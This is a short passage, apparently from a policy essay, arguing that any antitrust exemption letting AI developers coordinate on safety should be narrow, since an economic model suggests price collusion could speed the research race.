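A company can still slow down on its own, and a government can impose a limit, a review or a levy without any agreement between competitors. If a government instead grants the antitrust exemption that Hanley and Rao distrust, Segal and Whinston's two-firm model gives a reason to keep it narrow. In that model, a voluntary deal between the leader and a successful challenger, including one to keep prices high, makes both firms more profitable and so speeds up research. An exemption that let developers discuss prices as well as safety could make the race more profitable and therefore faster.
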